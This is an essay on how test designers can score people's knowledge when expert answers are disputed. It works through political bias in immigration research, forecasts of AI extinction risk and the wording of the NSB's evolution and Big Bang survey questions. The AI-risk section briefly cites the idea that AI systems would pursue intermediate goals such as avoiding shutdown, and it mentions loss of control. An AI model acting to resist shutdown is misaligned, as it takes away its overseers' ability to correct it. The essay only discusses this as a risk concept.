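Before the teams saw any data, the organisers asked each researcher whether their country's immigration laws should be relaxed or made tougher. George Borjas, a Harvard economist, later re-examined these answers with Breznau, who had led the original experiment. Their paper, *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, published in January 2026, reported that the teams' results had followed their politics after all.

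The researchers leaned pro-immigration. On a scale from 0 (tougher) to 6 (relaxed), nearly half chose 5 or 6, only 7.7 percent chose 1 or 2, and nobody chose 0. Borjas and Breznau counted a team as pro-immigration if more than half its members chose 5 or 6. Because the opposite view was so rare, they normally counted a team as anti-immigration if even one member chose 1 or 2. This gave 31 pro-immigration teams, 31 moderate ones and 9 anti-immigration ones.

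The table shows their raw results. A positive estimate means immigration increases support for social programmes. "Large" means in the top or bottom tenth of all estimates.

| | Anti-immigration | Moderate | Pro-immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | −0.019 | −0.008 | 0.014 |
| Large, significant negative estimates | 11.9% | 8.6% | 2.8% |
| Large, significant positive estimates | 3.7% | 5.0% | 5.9% |

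The differences in the averages are small, but they grew when Borjas and Breznau controlled for the teams' size, skills, experience and academic disciplines. The gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams was then 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031, which is about the distance from the 16th percentile of all the estimates to the 63rd. Anti-immigration teams were also 27 percentage points more likely than pro-immigration teams to report a large, significant negative effect.

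The percentiles are easier to trust than the units. Borjas and Breznau treat an estimate of 0.05 as a rise of 5 percentage points in support for each extra percentage point of immigrants, which would be an enormous effect. The 2022 paper describes the same estimates as standardised, so they may not translate directly into percentage points.

Borjas and Breznau traced much of the gap to five choices:

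- whether to combine the survey questions into one measure
- whether to measure immigrants' share of the population or net migration
- whether the model allowed for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

No single choice mattered much, but combinations of the five accounted for 68 percent of the gap. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that produced the most negative results, and only pro-immigration teams used those that produced the most positive. Other participants rated moderate teams' designs highest for quality, based on descriptions of the models without their results. That could mean that strong views lead to worse research, or just that reviewers prefer conventional designs.

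This need not involve dishonesty. Researchers have limited time, and Borjas and Breznau suggest that some may stop looking once they find a result that makes sense to them. The data don't show which models the teams tried and abandoned, so nobody can tell whether this happened.

Borjas and Breznau also explain why the 2022 paper missed the link. Its main analysis controlled for the teams' modelling choices. If politics affects results through those choices, controlling for them hides the effect, just as, in the minimum-wage example, controlling for party could hide the effect of a belief. That criticism is sound, but it doesn't fully explain the missed link, because the 2022 paper also found no link in simple correlations.

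### The reanalysis

The German sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl became suspicious partly because the simple correlation was missing. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (2026), they reproduced the published numbers but concluded that these depended on a coding error and two other questionable decisions.

The alleged error concerns how Borjas and Breznau handled academic disciplines. They sorted teams into categories such as sociologists, political scientists and various mixtures, and compared teams within the same category. A team that is alone in its category has no other team to be compared with, so it contributes nothing to the estimated effect of politics. Auspurg and Brüderl found that this had effectively excluded four teams, whose 80 estimates contradicted the ideology hypothesis. When they changed the coding to include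 those teams, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It was also indistinguishable from zero when they calculated and weighted the estimates as the 2022 paper had.

The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* quotes more of the reanalysis, in which Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions of the model. The effect was significant in only three: Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two close variants. Auspurg and Brüderl also warned that when a link appears only after adding controls, the cause is often a badly specified model. Borjas and Breznau say they controlled for discipline because disciplines teach different methods and may attract people with different politics. It is less clear why these differences would have hidden a real effect.

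Borjas and Breznau (2026) rejected the criticism in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, calling the claim of a coding error "simply false" and saying that nothing in the comment required a correction. In another version of the reply (Breznau and Borjas, 2026), they added that Auspurg and Brüderl had published checks of more than ten studies and found fault with all of them, which suggested that the checkers might be biased too. This argument is weak because people tend to write critical comments about studies in which they have found problems, and a critic's record doesn't show whether four teams dropped out.

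The original paper contains better evidence for the defence. Borjas and Breznau's *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026) report two other ways of coding disciplines. One uses only the lead researcher's discipline, which should leave fewer teams alone in a category, and the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams was still 0.068 and statistically significant. The effect was significant at the looser 10 percent level in 88 percent of 883 versions of their analysis. Each side decided which versions were reasonable enough to count, and from the same data one found the effect in nearly nine out of ten and the other in 3 out of 84.

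The supplement also shows that the data can settle little. Without controls, the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.03. The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from about −0.01 to 0.11, which includes both zero and the 0.085 that Borjas and Breznau reported. An interval this wide is unsurprising with only nine anti-immigration teams. Borjas and Breznau called their evidence exploratory and noted that the experiment was not designed to test for ideological bias. They also suspected that some researchers concealed anti-immigration views because the organisers would see their answers.

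It isn't obvious which result a pro-immigration researcher would want. A commenter on the blog post noted that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for the welfare state. According to the supplement, researchers' views on immigration policy were almost uncorrelated with whether they expected the hypothesis to be true. More than half expected immigration to reduce support somewhat, yet most of the teams' conclusions contradicted that expectation.

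The wide variation between competent teams is well established, even allowing for Engzell's criticisms. Whether researchers' politics explain part of it is not yet settled, so for now a designer should treat that claim as itself contested. The reanalysis shows only that this experiment can't reliably detect an effect of politics, not that there was none.

If the variation in findings is mostly unrelated to politics, the designer of an answer key can reduce it by averaging many studies. But if politics pushes results in a particular direction, averaging won't help much in a field where nearly half the researchers strongly favour one side and fewer than a tenth favour the other, because the average would lean the same way as the field.

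### How experts judge other people's claims

Randomized experiments give stronger evidence that values affect how researchers judge finished work. Borjas and Breznau describe two. In a 1975 study, psychologists reviewed a manuscript about the well-being of student activists who had occupied a campus building. The copies differed only in whether they reported that the activists were better or worse off than other students. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript significantly higher when it reported that the activists were better off. More recently, Norwegian researchers rated the design of a fictitious study of relations between majority and minority groups higher when its conclusion suited left-liberal views, although the design was the same in every copy.

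Javdani and Chang ran a similar experiment on economists, but varied the source instead of the conclusion. They asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with statements by prominent economists. Each participant was randomly assigned to see a statement with a mainstream source, a less mainstream source or no source. Participants agreed less when the source was less mainstream or missing, although 82 percent said that one should judge a statement only by its content.

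Some of this could be reasonable, since an economist who knows little about a subject may give more weight to a statement from someone with a good record. Javdani and Chang considered this explanation but thought bias fitted their results better, partly because specialists in a subject responded to the source much as other economists did. Still, the experiment measured agreement with short statements, and it does not show that economists' values change their research. A designer who polls experts can keep the source from influencing their answers by leaving names off the statements.

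The most direct evidence on economists' findings comes from a textual analysis that Borjas and Breznau cite. The researchers trained a model to predict economists' politics from the phrases in their papers, using economists whose donations or petitions showed their leanings. They then collected published estimates on the gender pay gap, job training, labour supply, minimum wages, and the effect of unions on productivity. Economists the model classed as liberal tended to report numbers that favoured government intervention, and those it classed as conservative tended to report numbers that favoured leaving markets alone.

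This doesn't contradict Caplan, because economists could be right on average while their individual estimates still vary with their politics. But the textual analysis found only a correlation and couldn't rule out every other explanation. Economists' findings might also influence their politics, since an economist who keeps finding that minimum wages reduce employment may become more conservative. A designer would do well to consult economists with a wide range of political views if politics shapes their estimates. But if their findings shape their politics, a politically balanced panel would give extra weight to the economists whom the evidence had failed to persuade.

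## Forecasts that cannot yet be checked, with AI risk as the example

Economists who disagree about the minimum wage can study what happened after past increases, but there are no past cases of human extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI) to study. Estimates of its probability range from below 0.01 percent to above 10 percent, and people's support for strict AI laws may well depend on which estimate they believe. A test or simulation about AI policy therefore needs either an answer about how likely extinction is or a good reason to leave the question out.

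### What would count as correct

Many forecasts can be checked eventually. In 2051 anyone will be able to look up whether a government defaulted on its debt by 2050, and a test designer could then mark people's old answers. But waiting won't let the designer mark a probability in the same way. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent and another puts it at 0.38 percent. Humanity's survival wouldn't show whose estimate was better, because both people expected it, and after extinction nobody would be left to mark their answers.

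The usual scoring method has the same problem. The Brier score for a yes-or-no forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If humanity survives, the forecast of 3 percent scores 0.0009 and the forecast of 0.38 percent scores about 0.00001. Both scores are almost perfect, but a forecast of 0 made without any thought would score even better. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) conclude in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, where the stakes are extreme and feedback is slow.

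A designer who still wants a correct answer has to choose whose answer to use. AI researchers understand the technology, but many have never studied how it might cause a catastrophe. Risk specialists have studied this, but some chose that career because they were already worried. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, earned that record mostly on questions about events no more than about a year away. Staff at AI companies see new models first, but they also have money and careers at stake. If the public's own answers were used to score the public, the typical respondent would be right by definition. An official scientific panel is another option, though whoever appoints its members could influence its answer.

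### The 2022 tournament

The best-known comparison of these groups is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It finished about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its results reflect what people thought before that release.

About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers, typically from universities, research labs and think tanks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the debate worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and everyone submitted new forecasts after another round of debate. Participants earned money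 for staying to the end and performing well, and the incentives encouraged them to persuade one another.

The experts and superforecasters argued for months and wrote millions of words, but their forecasts did not converge. According to the organisers' summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters.

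Suppose a designer puts this true-or-false statement on a test: "The chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 exceeds 1 percent." The statement is true if the designer uses the experts' median forecast and false if the designer uses the superforecasters'. A citizen who had read the tournament's results could give either answer and cite a group of skilled people in support. Setting a higher threshold for consensus wouldn't help, because the designer would first have to decide whose agreement to count.

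The disagreement also depends on which threshold the designer chooses. Both medians are above 0.1 percent and below 5 percent, so a designer could avoid the dispute by asking whether the chance exceeds either number. But few people's views on AI policy depend on whether the chance is above 0.1 percent.

Averaging the two medians requires choosing a method. The ordinary average is 1.69 percent. The geometric average, which many forecasters prefer for probabilities that differ by a large multiple, is 1.07 percent. Either would make the original statement true, though the geometric average only barely does. If the statement said "exceeds 1.5 percent" instead, which answer counted as correct would depend on the method.

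### Estimates since then

The largest surveys are of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) restates the results for one version of the question, which 1,321 researchers answered. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers have run the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

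The Forecasting Research Institute runs a newer panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, and puts the same questions to superforecasters and the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the latest risk estimates, from May and June 2026. The table also includes one estimate from users of the forecasting website Metaculus and one from the heads of AI companies, both taken from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). "P(doom)" is an informal name for someone's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity. The last row comes from *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), which quotes Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic.

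| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no end date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 | About 3% |
| Expert panel, 2026, assuming slow AI progress to 2030 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 2% |
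| Expert panel, 2026, assuming rapid AI progress to 2030 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 10% |
| Heads of AI companies, in interviews | p(doom) | About 10–25% |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | Above 10% |

The question was different in each of these sources. Disempowerment could happen without killing anyone. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is far more likely than extinction, so the panel's 10 percent does not update the tournament's 3 percent. Dates also change when forecasts are retold. Shendruk's article restates Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which is a much bolder forecast.

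A minority of the researchers gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent, while the median was no higher than 10 percent. Whether it is true that "AI researchers put the chance above 10 percent" therefore depends on whether the claim refers to the mean or the median.

Hubinger's statement was one of several in September 2026. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reported growing public interest in p(doom) after the warnings from Anthropic. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". A week later, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) described a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Words like "meaningful"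 and "moderate" are of little use to a designer, since one person may mean 1 percent and another 30.

Shendruk objects that numbers like Hubinger's sound scientific but aren't backed by data. This is right in the sense that there are no past AI extinctions to count, as there are past floods. But a speaker who gives a number still shows other people how worried they are, which saying "meaningful risk" doesn't do. The objection is stronger against treating such a number as the correct answer, because someone who doubts Hubinger's 10 percent hasn't overlooked a measurement.

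Superforecasters may also have changed their minds since 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey of the same panel from April and May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as affordable AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will have changed society by 2040, the average answer had risen in nine months by 0.39 points among superforecasters and 0.20 among experts. In the panel's next survey, in May and June, superforecasters gave a 70 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts gave 62 percent and the public 35 percent.

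On several questions, superforecasters now expect at least as much from AI as the experts do. This doesn't establish their current estimate of extinction risk, but it makes their 2022 figure of 0.38 percent look like a poor guide to it. A designer who used that figure in a 2026 test could be marking people against an opinion the superforecasters no longer hold.

### Can track records choose between the groups?

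It would be convenient if results could show whose estimates to trust. To see how much evidence this would take, imagine many independent events similar to extinction from AI. One group gives each a 3 percent chance and the other gives each 0.38 percent. Every time such an event fails to happen, the result favours the lower forecast by

(1 − 0.0038) / (1 − 0.03) = 0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.027

The ratios multiply when the events are independent. To favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1, the number of non-occurrences n must satisfy

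(0.9962 / 0.97)ⁿ = 20, so n = log 20 / log(0.9962 / 0.97) ≈ 112

Someone who started undecided between the two forecasts would then be about 95 percent confident in the lower one. A single occurrence would favour the higher forecast by 3 / 0.38, or about 8 to 1, enough to cancel the evidence from about 78 non-occurrences.

But we can observe only one future. If humanity reaches 2100 without AI destroying it, an undecided person's confidence in the superforecasters should rise from 50 percent to about 50.7 percent. Repeating the tournament's 78-year window 112 times would take more than 8,700 years.

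Researchers therefore look at how the same people did on questions that resolved earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the tournament's first 38 resolved questions. Four concerned AI: scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading long passages (QuALITY), and when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. The last column is the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

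| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups expected slower progress, but the superforecasters were further off. The four results clearly aren't independent, because language models improved faster than people expected and this affected all four questions. If the results count as a single observation, they favour the experts by roughly 3 to 1. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, which is stronger evidence than 112 uneventful trials would provide for the superforecasters.

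The experts' advantage also disappears when the other subjects are included, since the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, and were right only about AI. This makes it harder to tell whether the AI experts knew something the superforecasters didn't, or specialists just tend to expect a lot from their own subject.

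Neither group's members forecast well enough individually to settle the matter by reputation. On average, they did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a reason to combine the two groups' forecasts instead of choosing one group.

### More recent scores

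Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that readers should have expected whatever company leaders promised within six months to take six to eighteen months.

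Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the institute's panel, was also too cautious. In August 2025 Todd predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July.

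The biggest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had reported a median expert forecast of 60 percent that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That forecast correctly put the odds above even, and the solution came years before the deadline. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters still gave only a 5 percent chance of AI solving such a problem that year. The forecasters in Alexander's comparison include AI systems, which now match or beat the best humans on ordinary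 forecasting questions, so replacing human forecasters with AI wouldn't obviously help here.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that most of another survey's median forecasts for AI tests in 2025 were fairly close. The median for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The clear exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Todd found that most forecasters were also right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far. Alexander reports that some experts don't think forecasters have a special problem with AI. Todd chose which forecasts to revisit, and many of them depended on the same recent acceleration, so the long list of misses is weaker evidence for the ranking of groups than it looks.

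Even so, a test designer who always trusted the group with the best recent record on AI progress would now probably pick the company leaders. The probability on the answer key would rise from 0.38 percent to 10 percent or more. These leaders profit when people believe their products are powerful, and they keep building them despite the risks they describe. Neither fact shows that their estimates are wrong, but few citizens would accept a test on AI regulation that used the companies' opinions as the correct answers.

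### From capabilities to extinction

Accuracy about AI progress is relevant to extinction risk, but only to part of it. If weaker systems couldn't kill everyone, then

P(extinction from AI) = P(powerful AI is built) × P(extinction, if it is built)

Someone who expects powerful AI to arrive later than it will tends to underestimate the first factor. When superforecasters in the tournament assumed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled, to above 1.5 percent. The statement "the chance exceeds 1 percent" would then be true by their median too. Similarly, the 2026 panel's experts gave an estimate for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity that was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress.

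None of the resolved questions test the second factor. That factor depends on whether people can control systems more capable than themselves, whether those systems would have a reason to kill everyone, and how governments would respond to earlier disasters. Someone who predicted every test score correctly could still be badly wrong about these questions. Participants on the 2026 panel disagreed about them, and some expected smaller disasters to provoke protective laws before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of the population.

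The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether the tournament's more accurate forecasters held different views about long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero. This evidence is limited because the accuracy scores covered every subject, and someone can be good at predicting the price of hydrogen but bad at predicting AI. Still, it gives a designer no grounds for preferring either group's extinction estimate. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. The answer should help show which group was right about timing, though it will reveal little about the second factor.

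### Scoring forecasters against each other

When nobody can check a forecast yet, a tournament can score it against other forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing skilled forecasters into two separate teams and asking each person to predict the other team's median forecast. The prize shrinks as the squared difference between the prediction and that median grows.

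Ideally, the best way to guess what careful people will say is to work out the answer carefully oneself, but Karger and colleagues admit that this isn't guaranteed. In their example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. They could all research the question and say 500 million, all do a quick search and say 100 million, or all say zero. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. If everyone knows that at least one forecaster always researches the question, the others have to research it too.

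Another weakness Karger and colleagues list is that a forecaster may ignore something important because the other team probably hasn't seen it. They answer that large teams rarely miss important information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. Forecasters could also adjust their answers to fit the other team's expected bias, or coordinate with a friend on that team, so the organisers would keep membership anonymous.

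The method did well in a June 2021 experiment, in which 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. The researchers told one group that the most accurate forecasters would win $100, and told a second that the prizes would go to those who came closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. They drew a third group's winners at random. The median standardised errors, where lower is better, were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34. The first two were statistically indistinguishable, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used people's whole range of estimates, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better than the group rewarded for matching the panel.

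In a second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how various policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. No one can observe how many people would have died under a policy that the government didn't adopt, so ordinary scoring was impossible. The forecasters converged on recommendations that Karger and colleagues consider sensible in hindsight.

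In the experiment, the superforecasters were a good target because they were better at the questions, with a median error of −0.87. For extinction from AI, nobody knows which group is the good target. An AI expert who believes the chance is 3 percent should write 3 percent if scored against other AI experts, but 0.38 percent if scored against the tournament's superforecasters. Reciprocal scoring can reward effort within a group that people already trust, but a designer can't use it to decide which group to trust. It also rewards forecasters for repeating a mistake they all share.

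People can also confuse a forecast about the world with a forecast about opinion. The 2026 question about AGI is whether more than half the panel will agree that it exists, not whether it does. In an earlier case, the Forecasting Research Institute presented forecasts of what panel members would say as if they were plain probabilities, and later corrected its report, according to its *Introducing LEAP* and the discussion beneath it. Anyone who copies figures from such a survey into an answer key could easily make the same mistake.

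### Why the groups disagree

Experts may disagree about AI risk partly because some know more about the arguments. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that many were skilled in machine learning but knew little about AI safety. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown. The experts least familiar with such ideas were the least worried.

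If learning the arguments makes people worry, a designer has some reason to give more weight to experts who know them. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and those who find the first few pages unconvincing may stop. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations. This kind of selection can have a large effect. People who came to the public event on AI risk described in *Views on AI Existential Risk* gave an average estimate of 50.5 percent before it began, about three times the AI researchers' mean on a similar question.

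Unfamiliarity can't explain the whole gap, because disagreement persists even after long discussion. After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for two months in 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Neither group moved much towards the other.

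Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds about the long-term risk. They expected one of the best they found to narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 percentage point. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what happens after 2030, and about broader matters such as how quickly the world tends to change and how much evidence an unprecedented claim needs. A designer probably won't have the answer by 2030.

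The groups were much closer on the risk over the next thousand years. The worried group's median forecast was a 40 percent chance that AI would severely harm humanity, through extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30 percent. Some of the dispute about 2100 is therefore about timing and how bad the outcome would be. Both medians support the claim that the chance of severe harm within a thousand years exceeds 20 percent, but that claim wouldn't help a voter much in deciding which AI laws to support this year.

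## Scoring people without ruling on the disputed claim

A designer who doesn't know how likely AI is to cause human extinction can still ask what forecasters have said about it. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a higher chance than the median superforecaster. People on both sides of the dispute can correctly answer a question about that difference, because it exists whether the real chance is high or low. Attributed wording like this lets a designer ask about the claims of a theory or a group of experts without asking whether those claims are true.

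Another technique needs no answer key. The designer compares people's answers with one another and works out from the pattern of agreement who is probably reliable.

### The National Science Board's two questions

Survey researchers have tested attributed wording most thoroughly on evolution and the Big Bang. The National Science Board, which oversees the US National Science Foundation, publishes a report on science and engineering every two years. For many years it scored the public's knowledge of science partly on two true-or-false statements: that humans developed from earlier animal species, and that the universe began with a big explosion.

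Americans did badly on both the evolution and the Big Bang statements. In an experiment in the 2004 Michigan Survey of Consumer Attitudes, some respondents saw the plain statements, while others saw them prefaced with "according to the theory of evolution" or "according to astronomers". The Board's *Public Knowledge About S&T* reports that the preface raised the share of correct answers from 42 to 74 percent for evolution and from 33 to 62 percent for the Big Bang. The Board concluded that many Americans probably had religious reasons to doubt scientific ideas they knew something about.

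In 2010 the Board removed the section on evolution and the Big Bang from its report. The National Center for Science Education (NCSE), which campaigns for the teaching of evolution, describes the resulting dispute in *What happened to evolution at the NSB?* John Bruer, the chapter's lead reviewer, had recommended the deletion because the questions seemed like "blunt instruments". Louis Lanzerotti, who chaired the responsible committee, said the answers "conflated knowledge and beliefs". George Bishop, a political scientist who studies polling on evolution, thought that position was defensible.

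Jon Miller, who had devised the evolution question, asked how anyone could call a person scientifically literate who says the earth is at the centre of the universe, even if that person knows scientists disagree. NCSE's Joshua Rosenau called the omission "intellectual malpractice", and a White House spokesperson also criticised it. The deleted text included the finding that 45 percent of Americans accepted the evolution statement in 2008, compared with 78 percent of people in Japan and 70 percent in Europe. According to Big Think, which quotes a draft, it also described the Michigan experiment.

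Guinnessy (2010) reports in *A fresh look required for S&T indicators survey?* that Lanzerotti asked for expert workshops to re-examine the questions. The Board admitted in 2011 that deleting the text had been a mistake, and the results returned in the 2012 report. But the Board still left both questions out of the knowledge score, which now had nine questions instead of eleven. According to NCSE's *Evolution (partly) restored to NSB report*, the Board's new justification was that including the two questions would make little difference to the overall picture of Americans' knowledge.

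The Board's 2010 decision to leave the two questions out of the score was defensible, because the 2004 experiment suggested that they partly measured something other than knowledge. But the Board was clearly wrong to leave the results out of the report too, which hid the evidence of this problem. The 2012 justification is weaker than the original one. Even if two questions hardly change the national average, they can change how religious people compare with everyone else.

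### What the preface changes

Researchers have repeated the experiment several times. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, tested both prefaces in 2012, and NCSE's *Evolution in Science and Engineering Indicators 2014* gives the results. The National Science Board's *Science and Technology* (2018) adds a 2016 version. Dan Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project separately tested the evolution question on 2,000 people in 2014. The table shows the share who answered correctly.

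| Survey | Evolution, plain | Evolution, with preface | Big Bang, plain | Big Bang, with preface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2004 | 42% | 74% | 33% | 62% |
| General Social Survey, 2012 | 48% | 72% | 39% | 60% |
| Cultural Cognition Project, 2014 | 55% | 81% | not asked | not asked |
| General Social Survey, 2016 | 52% | not asked | 39% | 69% |

The 2016 survey also included a question about whether elephants descended from earlier species. Seventy-four percent of respondents said yes, 22 points more than for humans. People who know that elephants evolved are presumably familiar with the idea of evolution, so many of those who reject human evolution aren't rejecting it out of unfamiliarity.

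A rewording can produce more correct answers without making the question better, for example by giving the answer away. The National Science Board's *Testing Alternative Wording of the Big Bang and Evolution Questions* (2018) therefore compared how closely each version was linked to scores on the other nine science questions. People who got the prefaced evolution question right scored about 1.7 points higher on those nine than people who got it wrong. The difference was 1.1 points for the plain version and 1 point for the elephant version. The preface also improved the Big Bang question, raising the difference from 1.3 points to 1.7.

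In Kahan's survey, less religious people who understood more science were more likely to answer the plain evolution question correctly. Among more religious people, understanding more science made no difference or even made a correct answer less likely. With the preface, greater understanding went with more correct answers in both groups, which explains the improvement. Kahan concludes that the plain question isn't a valid measure of science comprehension. That goes a little too far, because the question worked as expected among less religious people, and answers to it had some link to answers to the Board's other questions. But a designer who used it would underestimate what religious people know.

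Kahan notes that the prefaced question may be too easy, since nearly everyone with even a middling understanding of science gets it right. Someone who has only heard that evolution is about animals changing could probably guess the theory's account of humans. Some respondents also tend to answer "true" to any question, which helps them when "true" is correct. A designer could partly address these problems by including false attributed statements.

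Another problem with "according to astronomers" is that astronomers change their minds. Science News' *Discuss Origin of Universe* (1959) reported a poll of 33 leading astronomers on whether the universe began with a big bang. Eleven said yes, 12 said no and 10 didn't vote. A designer who asked the public in 1959 what astronomers believed would have had no answer to mark as correct. Adding a date helps, because "in 1978, most American economists said that minimum wages reduce employment" will stay true whatever economists say later.

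A question that attributes the claim to a theory doesn't require a poll. For example, a test could ask whether employment falls in a simple model of a competitive labour market when the government sets a minimum wage above the market wage. Hill could answer "true" and still object that real employers often have monopsony power. This would have been a fairer question for Buturovic and Klein to ask, though it would test only whether someone knows the model, not whether they know what minimum wages do.

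### Is someone who knows the consensus but rejects it informed?

In the 2012 survey, the share who answered the evolution question correctly was 24 points higher with the preface. So roughly a quarter of Americans, possibly more, would presumably say that humans developed from earlier species according to the theory, but would not say that they actually did. No one can identify these people in the data, because each respondent saw only one version of the question.

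For a knowledge score, it seems right to give them the point. They know what the theory says, and the question asked nothing else.

Estimating informed opinion is harder. Suppose a statistician uses the prefaced question to estimate what an informed public would think about teaching creationism in schools. Setting everyone's score to the maximum simulates a public in which everyone knows what the theory of evolution says, but not one in which everyone accepts it. Someone who knows the theory but rejects it already has a perfect score, so the calculation changes nothing for them. Attributed wording therefore does no more to simulate acceptance of the theory than omitting the question would.

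Using the plain question instead would simulate a public that accepts evolution, but it would also require the statistician to rule on the disputed claim. It would also be hard to say what the simulated people are like. Ahlstrom-Vij's Brexit model kept each person's religion fixed. If someone rejects human evolution because of their religion, the statistician would have to imagine that person keeping the religion but losing a belief that comes with it. Many religious people accept evolution, but it isn't obvious that their views show what this person would think if better informed.

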